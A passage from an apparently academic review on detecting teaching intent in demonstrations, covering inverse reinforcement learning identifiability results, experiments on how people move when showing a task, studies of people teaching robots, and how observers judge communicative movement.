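The ordinary model can explain repeats as noise. An erratic walker might go back by accident, but her chance of doing so again is the same each time, so the number of repeats varies a lot. If she averages two per walk, she makes exactly two only 15 percent of the time and none a third of the time. The chance that she makes exactly two on each of five walks is about 1 in 14,000. A teacher's repeats should be more regular, because the learner learns less from each one than from the one before.

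So the restriction partly distinguishes teaching from ordinary behavior, at least on a grid where stepping on a tile changes nothing. This is harder in a kitchen, where every pass over a dirty pan makes it cleaner, and a cook who washes her hands for a long time in front of a novice ends up with cleaner hands. A purely physical reward can explain both. Even on the grid, the researcher has to rule out habits such as counting, which depend on the past but have nothing to do with a learner.

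### Lessons that leave almost no trace

Suppose the researcher knows the rule and knows that the woman doesn't especially like walking on grass. Then five grass paths in a row on an allowed lawn, or about thirty pavement paths in a row on a forbidden one, are strong evidence that she is the teacher with α = 4. But even a teacher sometimes departs from the lesson, and a single pavement path on an allowed lawn is 15 to 1 evidence against teaching, while a single grass path on a forbidden lawn is 22 to 1 evidence against it.

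A fairer estimate of the number of walks needed, starting from even odds, is

walks ≈ ln 19 / average of ln [P(path | teaching) / P(path | acting)]

where the average is over the paths a real teacher would take, and 19 to 1 is the ratio that turns even odds into 95 percent. The table also covers the teacher who weighs the lesson against the task.

| Teacher | Walks needed, grass allowed | Walks needed, grass forbidden |
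|---|---|---|
| α = 4 | about 5 | about 34 |
| κ = 5 | about 7 | about 42 |
| κ = 1 | about 107 | about 374 |

If the researcher initially believes that one walker in twenty is a teacher, every figure doubles, because the evidence first has to bring the odds up to even. The bottom row is discouraging because a woman with κ = 1 wants to inform the learner, but only enough to tilt her choices slightly, and hardly any dataset contains a hundred recordings of one person making the same choice.

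The figures for the forbidden lawn also depend on knowing λ, which sets how erratic the walker is. The only evidence there is that a teacher lapses less often than an ordinary walker, but an ordinary walker about two-fifths as erratic would lapse just as rarely. If λ is unknown, thirty pavement paths show only that the walker is careful, and recording more would not show whether she is teaching. The allowed lawn doesn't have this problem, since an ordinary walker with no preference splits her walks evenly whatever λ is.

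A teacher and a competent worker do the same thing whenever the efficient action is also the most informative one. This is probably true of many real lessons, as it is in the forbidden lawn example.

### Inferring wants and rationality together

The best-known general result in this area is about preferences rather than teaching. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a machine that has to infer both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it. They call whatever turns her reward function into behavior a planner. To make the machine's task as easy as they can, they give it a complete and accurate description of what she would do in every situation.

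"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner (a mapping from reward functions to behavior) connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. Because that planner would fit the person in any environment, recording them in more environments need not help. Acting cautiously doesn't guarantee the machine low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best achievable reward. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that it cannot rule out.

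The natural reply is that such planners are silly and that a sensible learner would prefer simple explanations. Most of the paper is an answer to this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any that fit:

- The woman wants nothing and just behaves this way.
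- She gets a reward for doing whatever she does, and takes it greedily.
- She gets a penalty for doing whatever she does, and perversely seeks it out.

Any good explanation of a woman's behavior already contains a program for generating it. A few extra lines turn that program into a reward for behaving in exactly that way. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost no complexity, so the explanation that she wants to avoid the grass and competently does so is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to walk on it and fails every time. The proofs of these results assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The further claim, that the explanation people would find reasonable is *more* complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments.

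The theorem covers teaching intent only indirectly. Teaching and ordinary action are two planners, and the theorem lets the machine consider every possible planner. The lawn calculations have answers because they allow only those two planners and a short list of rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves open whether a test between the two can work, but it shows that the shortlist of planners and rewards has to come from somewhere other than the behavior. They call such inputs "normative assumptions" and note that people must share some, since people often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational.

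This seems to be less of a problem for detecting teaching than for inferring human values. To find out whether an operator was teaching, a researcher can often look up what the operator was asked to do, but nothing comparable exists for a person's values as a whole. Reading an instruction sheet as sincere is one more assumption, but few people would dispute it.

### Using the wrong model of the demonstrator

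A robot that cannot tell whether the demonstrator is teaching might treat her behavior as ordinary and assume that the resulting error is small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a demonstrator may differ from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong. They study three models: a perfect optimizer, the noisy actor used in the lawn example (usually called Boltzmann-rational), and a variant in which she keeps her behavior as varied as the rewards permit.

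When the noisy model is correct, the robot recovers the demonstrator's reward up to potential shaping and one similar change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the average. Neither affects how the robot ranks policies in the environment where it learned, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless there. Skalse and Abate prove that this guarantee fails if the dynamics change even slightly, because two rewards that fit her behavior equally well can then be as far apart as their distance measure permits. The same is true if the robot discounts the future differently than she did.

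The noisy-actor model can be wrong in surprisingly few ways before a robot's inferences become unreliable. If the robot must rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about the demonstrator's noise level. More errors are acceptable if the robot only has to find the best policy. It can still do so with any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and whose most frequent actions in each situation are exactly the best ones. With the perfect-optimizer model, any error can make the inference unreliable.

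In the lawn example, this condition holds when the grass is forbidden. The teacher most often chooses the pavement, which is also the best choice, so a robot that mistakes her for an ordinary walker still learns the right policy. When the grass is allowed, both paths are equally good but she strongly favors the grass, so the condition fails and the robot concludes that grass is better than pavement. This is harmless when the paths are equally long, but elsewhere the robot might take a longer route just to walk on grass.

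Skalse and Abate also prove that for any model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behavior can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. They note that their proof relies on demonstrators who are almost indifferent between their options, and that a researcher might reasonably exclude such people. Excluding them is a problem for studying teaching, because when a task leaves the demonstrator indifferent, she can teach without giving up any reward. Her intent shows most clearly in such tasks, and a robot that ignores it is most easily misled there.

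These are mostly worst-case results. The robot has no guarantee, but the results don't show that it will usually be badly wrong. They also don't cover teaching as a sequence of actions. Skalse and Abate model behavior as depending only on the current physical situation, whereas the 2018 teacher also responds to what the learner believes. They leave environments with several agents, and ones where history matters, to future work.

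Later papers have extended this research without addressing teaching intent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't follow the assumed model, the procedure still has a well-defined answer, but it need not be their actual reward. A researcher who ran it on a teacher's recordings would get no warning of this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to a demonstrator's beliefs about how the world works, and asks what an observer can still predict about the demonstrator when conditions change. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) comes closest to the case of a teacher with a pupil, since one player responds to another. It shows that observing the two players under a single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to recover the reward exactly.

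### Better prediction, worse inference

Milli and Dragan proved with nine made-up observations that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse at inferring its cause. We can use the same numbers to show how this could happen when inferring intent, if we treat the observations as recordings correctly labeled as acting or teaching.

| Style of recording | Acting | Teaching | Chance if teaching, model A | Chance if teaching, model B |
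|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pausing | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Repeating | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In both models, two-thirds of people who are only acting are brisk and one-third pause. Model A matches the dataset perfectly, so it is the better predictor. If the labels are hidden and each model infers intent from even odds, both give the correct label a probability of 1 for every brisk or repeating recording, so they differ only on the three pausing ones, of which two are teaching and one is only acting. In Model A, pausing is equally common in both groups, so each correct label has a probability of 1/2 and all three have a joint probability of 1/8. Model B gives teaching a probability of 2/3 when someone pauses, so the joint probability is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27, which is higher than Model A's.

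Model A loses despite its perfect fit because the calculation starts from even odds, although two-thirds of these people were teaching. Model B exaggerates how often teachers pause, which happens to offset that error. If the calculation starts from the true proportion, model A scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and model B scores 16/125 (0.128), so model A wins. The example is therefore a warning about the prior on intent as much as about prediction.

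The problem can also arise with a correct prior, because predictive scores count everything a model gets right. A model that accurately captures walking speed or hand tremor may score higher even though those features are equally common among teachers and everyone else. The likelihood ratio is still the right way to compare two accurate models of a person. To choose between inaccurate models, a researcher needs at least some recordings with known intent to check the inferred labels directly. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models to infer those labels accurately from the start, but note that the calculation is considerably harder.

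### What breaks the ties

Most of these ties come from having more unknowns than measurements. Let *t* be the woman's taste for grass, P the penalty for crossing it when it is forbidden, and κ the weight she puts on informing the learner, all in units of λ. On each kind of lawn, the logarithm of her odds of choosing the grass is

allowed: t + 0.48κ

forbidden: t − P − 0.48κ

Filming her repeatedly on one lawn still gives the researcher only one number, which cannot determine three unknowns. Each remedy below either removes an unknown or adds a measurement.

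Knowing the reward removes *t* and P, so whatever is left must be κ. Rawat and Rust describe a parallel case from professional tennis. Anderson and colleagues were able to infer what servers believe about how each serve affects their chance of winning a game because they could reasonably assume that the servers wanted to win it, and because they placed some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take.

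Recording one person in several layouts adds measurements. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes her taste for grass and leaves P plus twice 0.48κ, so a researcher who knows the penalty P can solve for κ and distinguish a taste for grass from a wish to teach. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine rewards alone, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. No such proof seems to exist for rewards and teaching intent together. If P is unknown, these two lawns cannot determine κ, because an unusual dread of breaking rules would produce the same behavior as a wish to teach.

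Knowing the audience can separate those two. If the woman believes that the learner already knows the rule, she cannot raise his belief any further, so both 0.48κ terms drop to zero, but her dread of forbidden grass stays. A teacher should therefore change her route when the learner changes, while someone who is only walking should not, unless she cares who is watching for other reasons.

Changes in behavior over time can help in a similar way, but they can be hard to interpret. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who were still learning their task. In one environment, they chose four reward functions that lead a settled demonstrator to behave identically, so 500 of her trajectories could not show which reward was the true one. The same number from a learning demonstrator could, because the way she adjusted after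 each outcome depended on the reward. The observer has to account for that learning, however. In a grid with 25 possible rewards, an observer that wrongly treated a learning demonstrator as settled did barely better than the 4 percent it would get by guessing. A teacher's behavior should also change as the learner catches on, so a researcher who sees a new robot operator's movements change over a week has to decide whether she is adapting to a learner or getting better at steering.

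The cleanest remedy is probably to film the same person under two instructions, first to do the task and then to show it, with the same camera and onlookers. On the allowed lawn her log-odds are *t* when she does the task and *t* + 0.48κ when she shows it, so subtracting one from the other removes her taste without anyone having to measure it. Ideally, the order varies between people so that practice effects cancel too. Ho and colleagues gave the two instructions to separate groups, which supports conclusions about the groups but can't separate one person's taste from her intent. Both designs measure the effect of being asked to teach, so they don't show how often people teach unprompted.

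Even under favorable conditions, a fair amount of error remains. Milli and Dragan reanalyzed data from a grid experiment with known rewards and several rounds per person, comparing how well the two models described each participant. The ordinary model fit better for 89.7 percent of the people who were only doing the task, and the teaching model fit better for 70.0 percent of those told to teach. Some of the other 30 percent may not have been teaching, despite their instructions. If those rates held in a dataset where one person in twenty was teaching, only about a quarter of the people flagged as teachers would be teaching.

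Collection records address that problem because they change the starting odds. Suppose a dataset's documentation includes the instructions given to operators, and about half of the people given such instructions actually teach. Raising the starting probability of teaching from one in twenty to one in two multiplies the odds by 19. That is about the same shift as observing five grass paths on an allowed lawn or thirty pavement paths on a forbidden one, and it doesn't require knowing the woman's tastes, her noise level or what she thought the learner believed.

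## Experiments on demonstrators: how people act when they teach

In an experiment, the researcher writes the demonstrators' instructions herself, rather than having to find out what they were, as she would with an existing dataset. In the basic design, she gives two groups the same task and asks one just to do it and the other to show someone else how. Any difference between the groups may help researchers recognize teaching in recordings that don't include the demonstrators' instructions.

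### Routes that give away the goal

In the first experiment of *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues had people move around a small on-screen grid with three possible goals, marked %, # and &. One goal held a reward in each round, and the researchers told everyone which one. They recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, and excluded one whose data were incomplete. One group earned a bonus for each reward they reached. The other group had to show a partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did.

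Anyone who reaches a goal has already revealed where it is, so the second group could simply have gone there. Many did more. A player heading for & could go right and then up, or up and then right. Someone heading for # would also start by going right, so going up first gives the goal away sooner. For the two goals where this choice mattered, people in the showing group took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the other group. (The paper scores each goal out of three, but the sequence of rounds it prints has & as the goal only twice, so the true maximum may be slightly lower.)

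People who only wanted to reach the goal still took the revealing route about a third of the time, presumably without thinking about it. Seeing someone take that route once therefore multiplies the odds that they are teaching by only about 1.7, slightly less than seeing them take a single path across the grass does when the lawn is allowed.

When the goal was #, the teaching model predicted that both groups would take the same routes. But people in the showing group changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 rounds, compared with 0.26 for the other group. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were zigzagging to look as if they were heading straight for the goal, since the grid did not allow diagonal moves. If so, some people teach with gestures that the model doesn't include, and a test built on that model would miss those gestures.

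### The colored tiles

The second experiment used the game with three colors of tile. Before the eight rounds that counted, participants practiced by working out the safe colors from their own wins and losses. People in the showing group knew that an observer would watch their moves and then use what the moves taught on a different grid. They also knew that the observer's points would count toward their own bonus. The analysis included 58 people, 29 in each group.

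People who were showing revisited tiles 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 for people who were just playing. They also visited a wider mix of colors. Ho and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when a player visits only one color and rises as the visits spread more evenly over several. Entropy averaged 0.50 for people who were showing and 0.39 for those just playing. After their first colored tile, people who were showing spent 87 percent of their remaining visits on colored tiles, compared with 82 percent for those just playing.

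Both groups earned about the same number of points. Extra steps over safe tiles didn't lose points in this game, so teaching took only extra time. A worker with a weekly quota of video has less time to spare, so she would probably repeat herself less often than the participants did.

A reliable difference between two groups' averages can still be of little use for classifying one person. The reported test for entropy implies that the groups' averages were about 0.86 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between the averages would put about two-thirds of people in the right group, compared with half by guessing.

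Revisits look far more useful, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The standard errors in the paper imply about 1.5 standard deviations, while the test statistic reported with them implies about 0.7. A few people may also account for much of the average, since some participants took more than 25 steps in a round. The low rate among ordinary players, about one revisit every ten rounds, is more helpful. It suggests that on a grid like this one, a revisit is fairly good evidence of teaching, while the absence of revisits is weak evidence against it.

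Ho and colleagues fit the models to each person separately in *Communication in Action*. Λ, which measures how much better the teaching model fits, averaged 13.50 for people told to show and 3.47 for people told to do. It would average about 3 if the teaching model's three extra parameters only absorbed noise, so the second group's average is close to the value expected if nobody in it was teaching. The groups' averages differ by about 1.4 standard deviations, considerably more than their entropies do. Λ also varied a lot within both groups, with standard deviations of 8.78 and 4.63, so some people told to show must have looked like ordinary players.

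The fitted weight on informing the learner separated the groups much less clearly than Λ did, and the difference was only just significant. One likely reason is that the fitting procedure can describe a person who isn't teaching either by putting no weight on informing the learner or by assuming a learner who never learns anything. The teaching model's improvement in fit is therefore probably a better way to detect teaching than the estimated weight, which may not reliably measure how much someone wanted to teach.

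Ho and colleagues also gave these trajectories to an observer that was uncertain whether the demonstrator was teaching. On average, the probability it assigned to teaching was only about 0.09 higher for the showing group, presumably because it judged one short trajectory at a time.

The second experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, Experiment 1a in *Communication in Action* and the analysis by Milli and Dragan all use this dataset, so they are not independent replications. Their agreement means the result doesn't depend on one way of analyzing the data, but it cannot rule out that these participants were unusual or that the grid's layout encouraged looping.

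### Risky jumps

In the other experiment in *Communication in Action*, 80 participants had to show how something works rather than what to avoid. They earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Some tiles were green "jumpers", which could carry the player two tiles instead of one. They did so three-quarters of the time in rounds where they were strong, and a quarter of the time in rounds where they were weak. A player could usually leap over a red tile by using a strong jumper.

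Everyone knew whether their jumpers were strong or weak. The 39 people in the first group just played. The other 41 also had to show a partner which kind they had, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

A teacher can show her partner how strong the jumper is in two ways. She can jump many times where nothing is at stake, so that the partner can count how often a jump carries her two tiles. Or she can try to jump over a red tile, which makes sense only if she believes the jumper is strong. A partner who thinks about why she tried it can infer that belief even if the jump fails.

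People in the showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round, and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. The researchers compared these choices with those of two simulated teachers, one designed to teach a partner who could reason about a player's intentions and the other to teach a partner who could learn only from what the tiles did. Both jumped more than an ordinary player, but only the first took more risks. The participants therefore seem to have expected someone to interpret their choices, which is closer to a sign of teaching intent than repetition is.

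This is also better evidence than the tile game that people will sacrifice reward to teach, since extra steps and risky jumps both lost them points here. They had a good reason to do so, though, because the partner's answer was worth as much as reaching the goal. Few people who record chores for a robot have a financial stake in what it learns.

Λ averaged about 32 for people told to show and about 4.5 for people told to do, and none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the labels produced a difference as large. But the usual chi-squared test also rejected the ordinary model for people told to do (p < .0001). They had no one to teach, so the extra parameters more likely picked up something else, such as a liking for jumps. For screening unlabeled data, a recording of people known not to be teaching is therefore a safer standard of comparison than a threshold from a statistics table.

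### Height and speed

Players on a grid can only choose which tile to enter next. Someone moving a hand or a robot arm can also vary the height, speed and smoothness of the motion, and most people would look for these features in video.

*Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action* reports experiments that McEllin ran with Knoblich and Sebanz on a virtual xylophone. A projector cast ten keys onto a table, and a sensor on the head of a drumstick tracked every stroke. Twelve demonstrators each learned four-note melodies. They played each melody alone, then for a student who had to repeat it. The pairs were not allowed to talk about the melodies, so the demonstrators could teach only by playing.

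The demonstrators raised the stick higher when they played for the student (p = .004), and this increase was large compared with how much it varied between demonstrators. They did not slow down significantly on the way up (p = .16) or down (p = .06). With only 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate slowing, and McEllin treats the speed results with caution. People often mention slowness first when they describe teaching, but the evidence for it here was weaker than the evidence for height.

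In two further experiments, people played in time with a partner instead of teaching one. These leaders raised the stick higher in both experiments, even when the partner already knew the melody. They also slowed down more clearly than the teachers had. They slowed both the upstroke and the downstroke when the partner didn't know the melody. When the partner did, they slowed only the downstroke, probably to make it easier to hit the key together. A high movement may therefore mean that someone is teaching or just keeping time with another person, and a slow one would, if anything, suggest keeping time.

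It is also uncertain whether teaching caused the extra height in the first experiment. The student stood opposite and watched while the demonstrators taught, but faced the wall and heard nothing while they played alone. The teaching always came after the solo performance. Some of the extra height could be a response to being watched, like the larger movements Zimmermann and colleagues found.

*Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching* (Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz, 2022) deals with this problem better, because both of its conditions had an imagined listener and only the purpose changed. Skilled pianists played a short piece as if for an audience and as if for students who wanted to learn a technique, and half of them did the teaching version first. The technique was either articulation, which contrasts smooth notes (legato) with clipped ones (staccato), or dynamics, which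 contrasts loud notes with soft ones.

When the 31 pianists in the first experiment taught articulation, they played about 2 percent more slowly and clipped the staccato notes more, lengthening the gap between them from 128 to 134 milliseconds. When they taught dynamics, they did not slow down, but they made the changes between loud and soft more abrupt. The average jump from soft to loud grew from 20.9 to 24.3 on a scale from 0 to 127. They did not change how smoothly they joined the notes, which was irrelevant to that lesson. A second experiment, in which 20 pianists played part of a sonatina by Clementi, produced much the same pattern.

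These pianists exaggerated what they were trying to teach and changed little else about their playing. This makes a general detector harder to build, because the right feature to measure depends on the lesson. A program that measured only slow playing would have found slight evidence of teaching in one condition and none in the other.

The changes were also small compared with the differences between pianists. In the first experiment, teaching lengthened the staccato gap by about 5 milliseconds, while the standard deviation between players was about 20. A single recording by an unknown pianist would therefore give almost no evidence of whether she was teaching, though comparing recordings of the same pianist under both instructions might help. The effects could well be larger in a real lesson. No actual student was present, a metronome had set the tempo before each trial, and 21 of the 31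 pianists had never taught the piano.

### Demonstrations for infants

Psychologists call the exaggerated way that adults show things to infants "motionese". The name comes from a 2002 study by Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn, in which mothers demonstrated five unfamiliar objects either to their own infants or to another adult. According to the review *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, the mothers came closer and showed more enthusiasm with infants. McEllin also describes their movements with infants as simpler, more exaggerated and more clearly broken up.

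Later studies have added to the list. *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration* mentions differences in the size and speed of movements, how often parents repeat an action or hand over the toy, and how long they demonstrate what it does. However, Rohlfing et al. (2022) point out that researchers have described the changes in parents' speech well but have been much vaguer about the changes in their actions.

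These studies are less relevant to teaching intent than they appear, because the mothers were demonstrating in both conditions. The studies measure how a lesson changes when the learner is a baby, and they have no group who simply used the objects. A detector trained on such videos might only recognize people talking to babies, and could easily classify a good lesson for an adult as ordinary behavior.

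Teaching may not be the only reason for the exaggeration. Sacheli et al. (2026) ask how much adults change their movements just to start and sustain an interaction with an infant. A mother who waves a rattle in a wide arc may be teaching her baby how it works, or she may just be trying to keep him looking at her.

The same ambiguity appears in long-tailed macaques. Some macaque mothers clean their teeth with strands of hair, as people do with floss. *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* reports that they paused more, repeated the action more often and kept at it longer in each bout when their infants were within reach. The mothers may have been teaching, but the infants may also have been getting in the way. Researchers can't ask the macaques what they intended, and they usually can't ask the people recorded in a dataset either.

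### People teaching robots

Most participants in these experiments were teaching another person, or imagined that they were. Robot datasets come from people steering or guiding a machine, and the equipment itself has large effects on how they demonstrate.

In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm three tasks in three ways: by guiding the arm by hand, with a joystick and with hand gestures. Picking up a peg took an average of 17 seconds with hand guidance, 26 with the joystick and 38 with gestures. Wrapping a cable took 24, 65 and 75 seconds. The participants were teaching the whole time, so the equipment alone made some demonstrations three times as long as others of the same task. By comparison, teaching articulation slowed the pianists by about 2 percent.

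The joystick also broke movements into short segments, because users had to control position and rotation separately and sometimes stopped to think about which button to press. On video, these breaks could look a lot like someone pausing between steps to help a learner. But Vanc and colleagues found that demonstrations with many hesitations and corrections were less likely to work when the robot replayed them.

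The robot's requests can also change how people teach. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot that asks for demonstrations in easy situations first and harder ones later. In a study with 26 people, those who worked with this robot took less time and had fewer failed attempts than those who worked with a robot that chose its requests differently. They also gave better demonstrations afterwards, including in situations they had not practiced. People who have used different collection systems may therefore teach differently even when they are equally motivated to teach.

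*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that good intentions are not enough to teach well. The researchers began with a simulation in which scripts, not people, produced the demonstrations. One script grasped objects and another inserted a peg. Every demonstration completed its task without a collision. In some sets, the path, grip angle and timing stayed consistent across demonstrations, and in others one of the three varied. The researchers then trained a robot policy on each set of 30 demonstrations.

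Policies trained on the consistent sets succeeded 87.5 percent of the time at grasping and 62.5 percent at inserting. When any one of the three features varied, success fell to between 0 and 12.5 percent. The drop averaged 70 percentage points, even though every demonstration had succeeded.

Sun and colleagues then asked whether people could learn to give more consistent demonstrations. They randomly split 20 novices into two groups of ten. Participants moved real objects by hand while a headset displayed a virtual robot gripper at their fingertips. During practice, the headset showed one group a tube around the best path, colors that indicated a good grip, and a speed bar. The other group practiced the same number of demonstrations without this guidance. After practice, the researchers turned the guidance off, collected 30 new demonstrations from each person for each task, and trained a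 separate policy on each set.

| Task | Robot success, trained group | Robot success, untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Picking up five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

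The average advantage on the prism and the cube was 63 points, even though the guided practice had not included the cube. Two months later, with no refresher, the advantages on the new tasks were 24 and 39 points. The untrained group did as badly on the prism after about 90 practice demonstrations as before, so practice alone had no measurable effect on that task. Another ten people received general warnings about speed, collisions and the robot's reach while they recorded, and their robots succeeded only 20 percent of the time with the prism and 27 percent with the cube.

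The study tested only one type of policy on one robot arm, with objects that stayed still on a table, and experts had chosen the ideal path and grip in advance. A policy trained on thousands of demonstrations might handle variety much better than one trained on 30. But the effects are large enough that teaching people how to demonstrate would probably still help in many similar setups.

### Wanting to teach and teaching well

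Both groups were recording demonstrations for a robot, and nothing suggests that the untrained people cared less about whether it learned. They just didn't know what it needed. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer from how well a robot learns whether the demonstrator was trying to teach it. The man at Objectways who screws the same lid on and off a hundred times, for example, may produce very consistent data without thinking about the robot.

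People teaching other people also seem to show different signs of teaching from people trained to teach a robot. Teaching made people's routes more varied in the tile game, while the trained group's demonstrations became more uniform in the study by Sun and colleagues. After training, their paths to the prism varied about 85 percent less from one demonstration to the next, the typical difference between their grip angles fell from 19 degrees to 4, and the variation in their timing halved. The untrained group hardly changed.

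These two results do not directly contradict each other, because Ho and colleagues measured variety within a single round, while Sun and colleagues measured it across 30 repetitions. A demonstrator could visit every safe color in a round and still take the same route every round. In the obstacle task, participants also followed instructions to record 30 demonstrations on each side, and the trained group's robots used both sides. Even so, a detector that treated variety in general as a sign of teaching would probably have rated the trained demonstrators as less intent on teaching than the untrained ones.

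This is probably because people and robots learn differently. A human student who sees a detour wonders what it was for. A policy that learns by behavior cloning has to predict the next action from sensor data, which is harder when the demonstrator takes a detour for private reasons. The teaching model can account for this difference if the teacher has the right kind of learner in mind. But the best lesson for a cloning robot with little data may look like plain, efficient, repetitive work, and its movements would then be hard to distinguish from ordinary behavior.

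None of these three robot studies had a comparison group that did the task for its own sake. The studies compare devices, requests and training, so they cannot measure how much the wish to teach a robot changes what people do. Measuring that would require giving the "do" and "show" instructions from the grid experiments to people steering a real robot arm.

Until someone runs that experiment, the features in the table below are candidates at best. Their sizes come from different measures, so they cannot be ranked. One entry in the last column comes from *Moving higher and higher*, which is about people's tendency to copy the path of a movement they have just watched, even an unusually high one. An operator who has seen an exaggerated tutorial may repeat the exaggeration without meaning to teach anyone.

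| Feature | Change with teaching | Size | Measured by | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route that rules out other goals | More frequent | 1.82 times out of 3, against 1.05 | Ho and colleagues | Habit, a liking for that route, an obstacle |
| Returning to the same place | More frequent | 1.38 times per round, against 0.10 | Ho and colleagues | Correcting a mistake, or work that needs several passes |
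| Variety of places visited | Greater | Entropy of 0.50, against 0.39 | Ho and colleagues | Curiosity, boredom, exploring |
| Risky moves that reveal how something works | More frequent | Odds about 2.7 times as high | Ho and colleagues | A taste for risk, or a wrong idea of the odds |
| Height of movement | Higher | Significant with 12 demonstrators | McEllin | An audience, keeping time with a partner, copying a high movement |
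| Speed | Slower in some lessons | About 2% for articulation, none for dynamics | Tominaga and colleagues | The control device, inexperience, keeping time with a partner |
| Exaggeration of the technique in the lesson | Stronger | Staccato gap about 5 milliseconds longer | Tominaga and colleagues | Personal style |
| Uniformity across repetitions for a robot | Greater after training; effect of intent unknown | Path variance about 85% lower | Sun and colleagues | Long practice, a script, on-screen guidance |

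## Experiments on observers: whether intent can be read from behavior

People may move differently when they teach, but observers may not be able to recognize teaching from those movements. The difference may be too small to see, or observers may mistake it for something else. To test this, researchers show people short recordings or animations and ask whether the person moving meant to inform anyone. In many of these experiments, the researchers designed the movements themselves, so there is no actual intent to check the answers against. The results show which cues people rely on, but not whether those cues are accurate.

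### Judging movement alone

After measuring how people play a virtual xylophone for a student, the same researchers asked whether viewers would recognize the teaching. McEllin, Sebanz and Knoblich (2018), in *Identifying others' informative intentions from movement kinematics*, showed the player as a green dot moving among ten blue rectangles that stood for the keys. Twenty people each watched 180 animations. Every animation came from the average strokes of people playing alone, although the researchers told the viewers that half showed someone teaching a melody. The researchers left the strokes unchanged, made them 25 percent higher or lower, or made them 25 percent longer or shorter in time.

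People answered "teaching" more often the higher the strokes were. Duration mattered less, and its clearest effect was that shortened strokes looked less like teaching than strokes of normal length. In a later experiment with another 20 people, the height stayed the same and some sequences took up to twice as long as normal. These people answered "teaching" much more often for the slower sequences.

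That second result doesn't match the earlier study, where the real demonstrators raised the stick but did not slow down significantly. People apparently expect teachers to move slowly, whether or not they do. This expectation could easily mislead someone labeling robot recordings. For example, steering a robot with a joystick is slower than guiding it by hand, so a labeler might attribute more teaching intent to the joystick users when only their equipment was different.

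People's answers also depended on the options they were given. When the choice was between playing alone and playing in time with a partner, higher strokes made people answer "with a partner". When it was between teaching and playing with a partner, higher strokes made people slightly more likely to choose the partner (p = .041). People seem to take a high stroke as a sign that the movement is for someone else's benefit, but learn little from it about what the benefit is. A detector that offers only "teaching" and "ordinary" would probably label other cooperative movements, such as two people carrying a table, as teaching.

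As McEllin points out, these judgments were neither right nor wrong, so the experiments did not measure accuracy. Measuring it would require showing people real recordings of teaching and solo playing, in which the differences are smaller and less tidy.

People may do much worse with such recordings. In *Adults do not distinguish action intentions based on movement kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius showed participants an actor grasping an object in a natural-looking scene and asked whether the actor meant to drink or to put the object somewhere. The first experiment, with 30 participants, gave only weak evidence that people could tell. A second, preregistered experiment with 50 participants gave strong evidence that they could not.

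This null result came from a comparison of drinking with placing. It did not test teaching, and a teacher may exaggerate on purpose, which a thirsty person has no reason to do. McEllin also describes a study by Cavallo and colleagues in which people could tell from someone's reach for a bottle whether he would pour or drink from it. So people can sometimes read a purpose from a reach, but they may not be able to do so in ordinary kitchen footage.

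### Movements that accomplish nothing

People may recognize a wave or a wink as a message partly because, unlike most actions, it doesn't change anything in the world. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests this idea in seven studies.

The first experiment used a dot on a plain background. Participants learned that the dot was a person walking and that someone might be watching from above, and they rated how likely it was that the walker was trying to communicate. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative it seemed (r = 0.80, and 0.87 when the researchers repeated the study). In the second study, ratings rose when the walker repeated the same path more times. *Movement as a message*, an earlier paper on the same idea, had found that inefficiency, not visual complexity,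 drove such ratings.

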